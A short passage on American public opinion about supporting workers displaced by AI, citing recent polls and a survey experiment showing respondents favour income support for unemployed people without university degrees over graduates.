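Americans broadly favour helping workers affected by AI. Blake cites an October 2026 poll in which nearly 80 percent called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. In a survey of about 2,500 working-class voters for the campaign group Working Families Power, 84 percent supported free training for all workers displaced by AI, according to Common Dreams. Neither result shows that people would give workers displaced by AI priority over others who lose their jobs, or developers priority over clerks.

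In October 2024, Diessner and colleagues showed 3,916 Americans pairs of imaginary people who had just become unemployed and asked which should get more income support. The descriptions varied at random in age, gender, parents' background and education, but everyone had worked full-time for the same pay. A university education reduced a person's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. The effect was larger among respondents who thought graduates would find new jobs more easily.

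The researchers had also considered that respondents might blame those who had no degree, since governments had urged everyone to get one. Instead, respondents preferred to help people without degrees. This suggests that the public gives little weight to graduates having followed official advice if they seem likely to cope, though the experiment did not mention the advice.

Half the respondents first read that computers had helped graduates and hurt other workers, and they were even less willing to help graduates. Many developers have degrees and work with computers, so respondents would probably favor other workers over them. But the survey took place before most people had heard of coding agents. If voters come to believe that AI threatens programmers more than plumbers, the same concern for need could make them more sympathetic to developers.
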